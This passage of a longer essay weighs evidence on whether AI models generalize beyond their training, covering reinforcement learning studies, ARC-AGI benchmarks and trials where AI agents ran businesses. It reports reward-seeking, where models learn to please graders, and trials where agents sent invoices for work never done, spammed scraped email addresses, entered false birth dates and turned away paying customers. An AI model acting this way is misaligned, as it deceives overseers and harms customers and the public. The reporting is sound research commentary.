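Card games allow a stricter test because researchers can change a single rule. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 11 billion weights to combine four cards into the number 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt explained this. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rule from 11.5 to 15.0 percent, while fine-tuning on worked examples lowered it to 3.4 percent. In a navigation task, where training used compass directions and the test used "left" and "right", reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.8 to 91.8 percent and fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3 percent. The fine-tuned model had evidently learned the old rules rather than the task. However, reinforcement learning's gain of 3.5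 points in the card game was small for such a simple rule change.

Transfer between subjects is less consistent. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning helped a lot on tasks similar to the training data, but that the gains generalized inconsistently to other subjects and could vanish in those that required a different pattern of reasoning. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used 92,000 problems in six areas to train models on one area or several. The models readily improved at mathematics, code and science when trained on other areas, but improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables only when trained on those tasks directly. Cheng and colleagues link the difference to pretraining data, which contains far more mathematics, code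 and science.

That pattern is a problem for Ngo's argument, because practice seems to transfer best to subjects that the model's earlier training text covered extensively, while step 5 concerns jobs with few examples. One could reply that this text also includes plenty about business, even if the model has never run a company. These studies don't settle whether training on text about a job is enough for practice to transfer to it, since all their tests are short and have definite answers.

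### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Even a gain within mathematics might not be a new ability. The model may already have been able to solve the problem, only not very often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated this by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

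pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two test problems 2 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one 90 percent of the time and never solves the other. Its expected score with one attempt at each problem rises from 2 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts at each, however, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one. Training has made the model much more useful but reduced the number of problems it can solve.

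Yue and colleagues found that, in mathematics, programming and problems with images, trained models did better than the original models when each had one attempt at a problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The trained models' reasoning was also already within the range of what the original models wrote.

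With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck, even though its argument is wrong. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had answered correctly in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was valid. The result was similar in programming, where a wrong program has almost no chance of passing all the tests.

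The learning rule makes such a ceiling unsurprising, since training can only reward attempts that the model actually makes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) expresses the speed of learning as

dR/dt = κη σ

Here R is the average reward, σ is the standard deviation of rewards among attempts at the same problem, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. With rewards of 0 and 1, σ equals √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.43 in the programming example above (p = 0.25) and 0 when the model always fails. With κη fitted to a single run, the equation's predictions had a 0.79 correlation with the actual gains across 318 runs. Those runs rewarded aspects of good behavior rather than right answers in mathematics, but the reasoning about σ applies to both.

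A related cause of the narrowing is competition between strategies. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) models strategies as a population in which those with an above-average advantage grow at the others' expense. If algebra works slightly more often than drawing a diagram, training can drive out diagrams altogether, and the model then fails on the few problems that only a diagram would solve. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, has noticed the same loss of variety in fiction. He said that models reuse the same themes and character names after reinforcement learning, according to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Zhang Yaqi's (张雅琦) Chinese report on a discussion among AI researchers in September 2026.

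Other researchers disagree that the original model sets a fixed limit. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model solved some tasks that the original failed however many attempts it was given. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond its starting point if the problems come in a suitable order. This is compatible with the equation. A model learns nothing from a problem with p = 0, but practice on easier problems may raise p slightly above zero, and then the model can start to learn from it. Yue and colleagues tested models that other developers had trained, mostly on modest sets of problems, and they suggested longer training and better exploration as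 remedies.

The distinction between new and more reliable abilities also becomes less clear as tasks get longer. If a proof has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 99 percent, it will succeed 61 percent of the time. Although no single step is new, completing the proof is in practice a new ability. General models have since proved major open conjectures, and it seems very unlikely that their pretrained versions would have found the same proofs in a thousand tries.

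Much of the improvement may come before reinforcement learning begins. By Zhang's account, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said in the same discussion that mid-training, a stage in which developers feed the model large amounts of artificial reasoning data, brings it about 80 percent of the way to the final result. The changes that reinforcement learning then makes to the weights also seem to be simple. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that a single dominant direction of change in the weights accounts for over 99 percent of the improvement in reasoning. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities the model already has, although a simple change can still have large effects.

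Yue and colleagues found one reliable way to add new reasoning, which was to fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions. But this method damaged other skills in Huan and colleagues' experiment. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the company Baseten, described the same trade-off in September. According to Zhang, he said that reinforcement learning changes the weights so little that a model keeps its general abilities, but for the same reason it can't add much new knowledge.

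### The argument from spending

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if skills transferred well, AI companies should not need to teach them one at a time. Yet a supply chain of firms builds training environments for them, which are simulated or replicated tasks with a way of scoring results. Some environments teach a model to navigate a web browser, others to build financial models in Excel. AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, likewise described the leading companies as focused above all on expanding the computing power for reinforcement learning.

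A new office worker picks up the software and local habits on the job, without a special course for each. Dwarkesh Patel argues that if models will soon learn this way, training them on such skills in advance is pointless. If that training is worth paying for, it must be because models will remain poor at learning on the job, and then AGI is not close. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* adds that workers do a hundred things a day that require judgment and context, and that these vary by person and by day. So no fixed set of skills could automate even one job. Patel also points out that people need very little training to operate today's robot hardware remotely, which suggests that what robots lack is a learner as good as a human.

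A week earlier, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told Patel that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people".

The spending is good evidence that transfer is incomplete. Nobody would pay for an Excel environment if practice at mathematics already made models expert at Excel. But the dilemma leaves out the many possible cases in which skills transfer substantially and direct practice still helps. Suppose practice on fifty other programs raises a model's success rate in an unfamiliar one from 30 to 60 percent, and direct practice would raise it to 90. A company with customers who use that program would still buy the environment, despite the substantial transfer. Employers train graduates for much the same reason, without thinking that graduates can't generalize. An environment can also pay for itself within a year or two, so buying one is weak evidence of what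 a company expects of models five years from now.

### Could enough environments produce generalization?

Buying these environments could even be the way to general ability. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), an essay from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, compares them with the web pages used to train GPT-3. It predicts that reinforcement learning will move from a few environments to thousands of varied ones, and that the resulting models will adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. Radford and colleagues reasoned the same way about datasets in 2019, when they counted each one as a single example of a task. On this view, the companies had so far bought far too few environments to find out how well models can generalize.

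A reader of the essay replied that good automatic tests for many tasks would not guarantee success at new ones. This is a fair objection to the analogy between web pages and training environments. Web pages cover almost everything people write about, but environments cover only what someone could build and score, so even ten thousand of them might all be variations on programming.

*LegoEnv* (2026) gives an early and rather discouraging result. Its environments are built by recombining a stock of modules, and the program that checks each environment also supplies the reward. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, trained on 1,516 of them, mostly ones that a teacher model had solved in one to six of eight attempts, plus 220 that the teacher had never solved. The model's pass rate on the test tasks rose from 37.6 percent to between 38.3 and 41.3 percent within 40 steps and stayed in that range. Every saved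 version did better than the original, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The training reward kept rising, so the model was still improving on its training environments after it had stopped improving on the test tasks.

After two weaker models trained on solutions from the *LegoEnv* environments, their scores also fell by five to eight points on a test of whether a model refrains from using tools that don't fit the request. Every request in these environments asks the model to change something, so nothing rewards it for declining. These models learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but a reward that never favors declining could easily have the same effect.

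A single study supports only limited conclusions. Its 1,516 environments are built from shared modules, so they may be less varied than the same number built separately, and 1,516 is at the low end of the range discussed in the Mechanize essay. Lambert notes that frontier post-training now takes resources that few outside the large companies have. Public studies therefore use smaller models and much less training than frontier systems do.

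Researchers at AI companies have seen more, but they mostly report impressions. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Millidge was asked for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence might still not have transformed the world by 2036. He said AI might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, but "the true spark of generalization" might never come, so a gap between simulation and reality would block everything else. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some generalization in practice. Schulman agreed about the risk and emphasized judgment. He told Patel that each new model amazes people but starts to feel dumb after a month or so, as they run into its weak points and its inability to check its own work well enough.

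O'Neill's explanation of why progress looks steady makes the evidence harder to interpret. According to Zhang, O'Neill thinks a model's success rate on a single task can jump from 0.5 to 90 percent during training, and that averaging over dozens of tasks hides the jumps. A smooth curve on a broad benchmark could come from one general skill improving slowly or from many separate skills being learned one after another. O'Neill also believes practice at shorter tasks helps with longer ones, which would be real transfer, but the average score can't distinguish transfer from separately learned skills.

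### Work that no program can check

If practice transfers only to similar tasks, AI should improve faster on tasks whose results programs can check than on other tasks. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think this is happening. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. GPT-6 Astra looks like an example, since it scored far higher on the hardest tier of FrontierMath than on HealthBench Professional, although scores on such different tests are not really comparable.

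Zhang reports that O'Neill drew a similar line within research, between work with a clear, measurable goal, which AI can optimize, and open-ended science, where nobody can specify the goal beforehand. Schulman said of his own field that companies need many people for post-training because somebody has to decide how a model should behave in countless situations. A verifier is useful only after someone has made those decisions.

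However, skills can transfer even while the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks grows. Suppose AI improves from 50 to 95 percent on checkable tasks and from 40 to 60 percent on open-ended ones. The gap grows from 10 points to 35, but performance on open-ended tasks still improves by half, perhaps because of practice on checkable ones. If open-ended performance stayed flat while practice on checkable tasks increased, that would be evidence against transfer. Some open-ended tasks are also becoming checkable, because developers can have one model grade another's essays or medical advice against a list of criteria. Developers can then train models on these tasks, provided the grades are reliable.

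A new theory of reinforcement learning seems at first to support those who expect training on mathematics and code to improve other abilities. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during training. It predicts that more varied training, with total computing power held fixed, favors strategies that work across environments. For example, if a model makes a million attempts in one environment, a trick that works only there has a million chances to earn reward. If the same attempts are spread evenly over a thousand environments, each local trick has only a thousand chances, but a habit that helps everywhere, such as checking one's work, still has a million.

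Variety should therefore produce generalization, as Mechanize hopes in its essay. But checking one's work is only one of the habits that help everywhere. Another is working out what the grader rewards and supplying it, and van der Weij and colleagues give reward-seeking as an example of a strategy that variety favors. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, likewise predicts that reward-seeking can be very rare at the start of training and still dominate by the end if the environments are diverse enough. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line when starting frequency and diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in starting frequency requires multiplying diversity by roughly the same factor.

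A model that had learned to please graders would do very well wherever there was a grader, including in environments it had never seen, but might do much worse on work that nobody scored. Its strategy would have generalized, but the gap that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe would still grow. The theory is therefore compatible with the gap, and which strategy a model learns matters more than whether that strategy generalizes.

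The evidence on that is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI showed invented documents to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. The documents described what the model's grader and another authority, such as its users, each liked. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training with verifiable rewards, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, which would be consistent with the theory, or the effect may be specific to o3. A more direct test of transfer would have experts judge work that no grader had ever scored, and compare models that practiced in many kinds of environment with models that used the same computing power on a few.

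## Can AI now handle tasks it was not trained for?

The most direct test of generalization is a task that neither the AI nor its developers have seen before. Such tasks are hard to find, because developers know most tests in advance and can train for them. To get around this, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Its later versions have become the best-known test of whether AI can learn something unfamiliar.

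### Buying skill with practice

Chollet argued that developers can make a system as skilled as they like at any known task by building human knowledge into it or giving it unlimited training data. For example, a program could store a huge number of video game situations, each with a good action, and respond to a new situation by copying the action from the most similar stored one. With enough data it could play any video game well, but it would have to start again for the next game.

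OpenAI Five, a program for the video game DOTA 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players at a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to win.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Roughly, each task contributes

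skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over many tasks. Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is what it learns from on the way to the skill. Generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond the situations that the system and its developers had prepared for.

Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at chess, one after 500 games and the other after five million. They rate equally under Ngo's results-based definition, but the first rates much higher under Chollet's. Chollet's definition is close to efficient learning, the second of Ngo's three meanings of generality.

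The formula is hard to apply to language models, because pretraining gives them far more knowledge than any person has. Chollet recommended comparing only systems with similar priors. He designed ARC to require little more than the basic understanding of objects, numbers and space that people have from early childhood, so that training on a lot of text wouldn't be enough for a model to do well.

### A puzzle and a game

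An ARC puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and in the original test it had three attempts to get every cell right. One of Chollet's puzzles asks for the missing part of a symmetrical pattern. In a much smaller version, with numbers for colors and 0 for the gap, a pair might look like this:

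```
First grid     Second grid
1 2 2 1        1 2 2 1
2 3 3 2        2 3 3 2
2 3 0 0        2 3 3 2
1 2 0 0        1 2 2 1
```

The solver must work out each puzzle's rule, such as symmetry, without being told, and the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle. A typical person can solve most of these puzzles without practice.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with short games. The player gets a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and a list of allowed actions, but no rules, stated goal or names for the objects (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player can find out what an action does only by trying it.

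One of the games, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by the foundation that runs the tests, describes how Astra played it when it could write and run its own programs:

1. Astra started with navigation and wrote a program to find routes through the maze.
2. It added a second program with the rules of combat.
3. It wrote a third to model how the patrols moved.
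4. A fourth compared its predictions with what happened in the game, so it could find mistakes in its understanding.

Astra wrote a new set of programs like this for each game.

### How quickly the scores rose

GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in the first version of the ARC test. The ARC Prize foundation announced a breakthrough by OpenAI's o3 on December 20, 2024, and released harder versions of the test in March 2025 and March 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the newest results, based on figures that the foundation published on December 4.

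| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| First | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation |
| Second | 2025 | Best contest entry | 24.0% |
| Second | December 2026 | Best contest entry | 91.3% |
| Third | March 2026 | Best leading model | 0.5% |
| Third | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Third | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% with preserved reasoning |
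| Third | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% with preserved reasoning |
| Third | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% standard |

By the first estimate, o3's lower score cost about $20 per puzzle. Astra's two scores cost about $26,000 and $19,000 for the whole test. People were much cheaper, as ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

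The first version lasted five years, the second less than two and the third about five months. The leading models did badly on each version at first.

### What the scores on the games measure

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs as well as whether it wins. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not chosen for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. If the median is 40, a model that finishes in 40 actions or fewer gets full credit, one that takes 80 gets less, and one that never finishes gets nothing. Each action gives the player a little more experience with the game, so the score is a practical version of Chollet's measure.

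With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than humans even after it could win. However, the comparison doesn't include the computation a model does between moves, which can be enormous.

The two September figures came from the same model run with different software. The standard software gives every company's model the same simple setup, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other software also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and condenses the record when it becomes too long. OpenAI's earlier *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the standard software, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all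 six levels when its reasoning was preserved.

The gap comes from what Astra loses when it has to choose what to write down. It can't come from what Astra learned in training, because the weights were identical in both tests. With the standard software, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent, depending on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed. It scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting when its reasoning was preserved.

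The 99.9 percent figure is fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The score with the standard software is fairer for comparing companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with that software. That score may also be the better guide to performance on long jobs. A game takes a person about ten minutes, but nobody can remember every thought from six months of work, so knowing what to write down matters more as a job gets longer.

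Software can also contribute more than memory. Zeng and colleagues reached 99 percent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, without changing the models' weights. Their software makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They designed this method for games of this kind, so some of the credit belongs to them rather than to the models. They also used Fable to replay the games on which Opus scored below 80 and kept the better result, which can only raise the total.

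### Had the models practiced on similar puzzles?

The test games are hidden, but developers have been able to learn the format from the public games since March 2026, and they could write thousands of similar ones for reinforcement learning. Chollet had recommended avoiding tasks for which people can produce new data at will, because developers can then get a good score by training on enough of it. ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't discuss whether OpenAI trained it on games like these.

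Practice probably helps with the earlier versions of ARC. OpenAI included puzzles from ARC's public training set in o3's training. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that started from random weights and trained for an hour and a half on ARC puzzles alone. It solved 44 percent of the public test puzzles in the first version, but only 7 percent in the second. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached 35.7 percent on the second version in the 2026 contest. GPT-3 had over two thousand times as many weights and solved none of the puzzles in the easier first version. A system can therefore score 40 percent on ARC without being able to do anything else.

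One of the leading contest entries combined practice with learning on the spot. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system around an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that scored 75.6 percent on the contest's public leaderboard for the games. The system never trained on the test games and learned each one by trying short series of actions and keeping files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs. But one of the two submissions selected for the contest used weights from reinforcement learning, and Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together.

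Practice can't fully explain Astra's result, because each hidden game has its own rules that Astra had to discover. Training on similar games could have taught it how to explore, for example by trying each action once and watching what changes. That habit would help across games of this sort, but it might not help at all with a task where actions take weeks to have an effect.

The low scores at each launch are harder to explain if models generalize well. A person who had mastered the puzzles of the second version would not have scored below 1 percent on the games. The standard software was partly responsible, since preserving GPT-5.6's reasoning tripled its score of 7.8 percent, but the result was still far below the human level. According to Faisal, a fourth version, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can invent new ideas. Its first-day scores will be more informative than those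 a year later, because developers will have had no chance to practice.

### A simulated company

All of these games have fixed rules and clear goals. Ngo's example was running a company, where the rules are unclear and change over time. Researchers first tried a much simpler business, a simulated vending machine. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by the startup Andon Labs, a model runs the machine, starting with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But some runs failed after the model misunderstood a delivery date.

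Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-Bench*, object that the suppliers in Vending-Bench are played by an AI, which may reward a model for promises no real supplier would believe. Their own test follows explicit rules instead. A model runs an imaginary software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research, negotiates with large customers and replies to complaints on social media. It can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it must infer both from sales records and complaints. Competitors improve, tastes change, and money spent today may bring in revenue only weeks later.

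Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. The company went bankrupt in 25 of the 48 runs, and only three models ever finished with more than they started with.

| System | Cash at the end of best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Program with simple fixed rules | $15.8 million | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
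| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |

The better models were good at parts of the job. Opus 4.8 wrote programs to estimate which customers would leave, and Fable 5 forecast its cash under several scenarios and kept adjusting its strategy until late in the run. But they were inconsistent. GPT-5.6 Sol made over $10 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two.

A simple program beat every model. It kept its prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use. But it won because Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator, which the models couldn't do. This makes it a small example of the task-based approach. Nobody has an accurate simulator of a real company, so the result doesn't help much with Ngo's problem. The program also wasn't close to the best possible result, which Chen and colleagues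 estimate at about $2.2 billion.

The simulation's length was not the only difficulty. When Chen and colleagues shortened it to 50 days, none of the models they tested made a profit, although 50 days may be too short for early spending to pay off. Memory could again be part of the problem, because the software cleared the model's history at the start of each simulated week and left it only a file of notes. Astra and other models released since the summer might do better.

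### Real businesses

In a 2025 trial called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The shop's worth fell from $1,000 to under $800. Newer models with better tools later mostly stopped selling at a loss.

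In 2026, Andon Labs put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, with people doing the physical work. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that the café took in $5,700 in its first month or so and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setting up. The agent arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and got a permit for outdoor tables. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It ordered too much bread on some days, and on others ordered it so late that the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu.

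The café agent did best at jobs with a clear end, such as getting a permit, and worst at repeated judgments that depended on what it had already done. Its work on jobs with a clear end is still good evidence of generalization, because probably nobody had trained Gemini to open cafés in Sweden.

Some trials went worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model had 24 hours to grow an existing phone app. It made several legitimate improvements to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The number of users went from 61 to 66, new revenue was zero, and the balance fell from $350 to $250.50. The company then gave seven models $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible. None of them earned anything in 72 hours, according to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431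 for work it hadn't done, Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam, and another model, Muse, chose to sleep for more than 40 hours. (Bottleneck Labs canceled the invoices.)

The newest trial used the strongest public models. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each thought up and ran five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business. All 15 lost money, from $18 for one that sold nothing to $503 for a service that printed funeral programs on the same day. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the totals:

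| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent $65 per business on advertising, asked for human help 21 times, and turned away paying customers because it read a 24-hour delivery rule too literally. Neon asked for less help, but twice entered false birth dates on forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Only Fable 5.2 sold steadily, but it turned just 1.7 percent of ad clicks into sales, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people.

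These losses are weaker evidence than they look because the businesses ran for only 77 hours. Many companies founded by people would also lose money in their first three days, when they have paid for advertising and nobody knows them yet. Andon Labs did not compare the models with human founders working under the same rules, one of which banned contacting strangers to sell to them. The conversion rate is more useful because it can be compared with a human figure, although an established business has advantages over a new one. Faisal writes that Andon Labs considers the models close to being able to run a profitable business.

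This evidence gives little support to Ngo's claim that skills learned from tasks with plenty of data will be enough for a job like this. The models could write software, answer customers and buy advertisements, but they were much worse at deciding which of these to do and at remembering what they had done. The evidence doesn't contradict the other half of his argument, that directly trained systems won't be the first to succeed at it, since nobody has trained an AI on company data alone and shown that it does better.

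### Learning within a session and learning that lasts

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought the café's odd orders came from the agent's limited context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Landymore reports her saying that the agent completely forgets an old order once it drops out of the window.

Nearly all current models learn on the job without any change to their weights. A model can learn the rules of a game from its own moves, but it can use them only while they are in its context window or in a file that it opens. In a new session without that file, it has to learn the rules again.

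An AI can keep much of what it learns in files, as Frieder's system shows, but files suit facts and procedures much better than skills nobody can describe. An AI managing a café can write down that the café sells 40 sandwiches on a weekday and 70 on a Saturday. A human manager also gets better at guessing how rain or a nearby concert will affect sales, and may not be able to explain their guesses. Training could put this kind of judgment into the model's weights, where it might also help at the next café.

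The difference affects how one applies Ngo's test, which allows a system weeks or months of practice at a new task. A person changes over that time, but a model that spends three months in a job gains only what it can write down and find again, so it may not perform much better on its 90th day than on its second.

Developers can't simply keep training a model while it works, because new training tends to damage old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In a network with a single weight, one task might need the value 2 and another the value 5. Training on the second task moves the weight to 5 and ruins performance on the first. Large networks have billions of weights, but their tasks share many of them. The model that Huan and colleagues trained to imitate mathematical solutions had a milder form of this problem when it got worse at following instructions.

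Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think that this makes current language models the wrong kind of system. They have started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that people once didn't need the term "continual learning" because all learning was continual. He thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

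Their main argument, which they call the big world hypothesis, is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent learns beforehand is therefore only an approximation that the agent has to keep correcting. They consider training on artificial data "a big mistake" for the same reason. If they are right, no number of training environments will prepare a model for every company. This agrees with Ngo's view of simulators but conflicts with Ngo's hope that a broadly trained system will need little further learning.

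In an earlier version of his view, Sutton pointed out that animals learn from experience without reading the internet. Andrej Karpathy replied in 2025 that animals don't start from nothing either. He argued that a newborn zebra can run within an hour because evolution has already given it most of what it needs to do so, and that pretraining is a crude substitute for evolution. This is a good defense of pretraining, but Sutton and Javed could accept it and still object that a model stops learning once its training ends, while a zebra keeps learning after birth.

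One could also reply that an agent can correct its approximations without changing its weights. Astra began each ARC-AGI-3 game without knowing its rules and built an accurate model of them from its own moves. Developers also release new models every few months and can train them on what earlier models got wrong, which is a slow form of continual learning. But an update for all users can't include what one agent learned about one café unless the developer collects that experience. The disagreement is mostly about whether an agent can use long context windows and good notes to retain skills as well as information, and results from ten-minute games can't resolve it.

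Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm he helped develop. The algorithm regularly resets a few of the least useful units in a network to new random weights. In the published experiments, networks trained this way kept learning new tasks, while networks trained the ordinary way gradually lost the ability. Learning new tasks is a different problem from remembering old ones, so his claim still needs to be demonstrated, especially in networks as large as today's language models.

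### Has AGI arrived?

When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, it announced that the model had saturated the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), an analysis from a research association, points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

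Brockman's case is strongest on unfamiliar games. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra met this standard on ARC Prize's own games, using fewer actions than people needed. The foundation still declined to call Astra AGI. The games always respond to an action in the same way and have a definite goal, so they leave out much of what makes real situations difficult.

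The researcher Gary Marcus answered Huang by referring to ten tasks he and Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. According to AGI Society, the two would count success at eight of the ten as strong evidence that a system is general. One of the tasks is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and Astra's results come close to that. Others, such as writing a novel good enough for a major prize, need long, open-ended work that no program can score.

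AGI Society also warns against adding up what different systems can do when judging generality. The Navier–Stokes proof, for instance, came from a stronger internal model rather than from Astra. If such results were combined, a company with several specialized models could announce AGI by listing their best results together.

AGI in Ngo's sense has to handle tasks that have little data, so the businesses are a fairer test of it than the games. The models released since September haven't passed that test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result for ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. But an employee has usually had months to learn how a particular office does things. A model that fails such a task may be poor at generalizing, or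 it may only lack that experience and a lasting way to learn from it.

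## Could many specialized systems together outperform humans?

The models that lost money running businesses were still good at parts of the job. Large companies depend on people who can each do only part of the work. Perhaps many specialized AI systems could likewise outperform humans together, even if no single system could do everything. Drexler (2019) worked out this idea in the most detail in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and called it comprehensive AI services.

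### How the services would work

An AI service performs a bounded task for a client, which can be a person or another program. A bounded task has a limited result and uses limited time and resources, but the service performing it can have broad knowledge. A translation service, for example, might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering, and its task would still end when it had translated the text.

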